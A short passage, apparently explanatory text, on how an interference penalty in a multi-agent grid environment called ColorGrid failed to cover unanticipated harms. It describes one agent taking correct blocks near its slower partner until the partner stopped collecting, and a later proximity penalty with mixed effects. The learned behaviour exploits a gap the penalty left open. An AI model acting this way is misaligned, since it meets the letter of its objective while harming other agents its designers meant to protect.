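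An interference penalty can miss harms that its designer didn't anticipate. The penalty in *ColorGrid* covers only blocks of the wrong colour. When one agent learned faster than the other, it also took the correct blocks near its partner, and the slower agent stopped collecting altogether. The researchers then added a penalty for being within ten squares of each other. In the version where only the leader knew the goal, this gave the follower room to explore, but the follower stopped collecting blocks again once the penalty for wrong colours began to rise.
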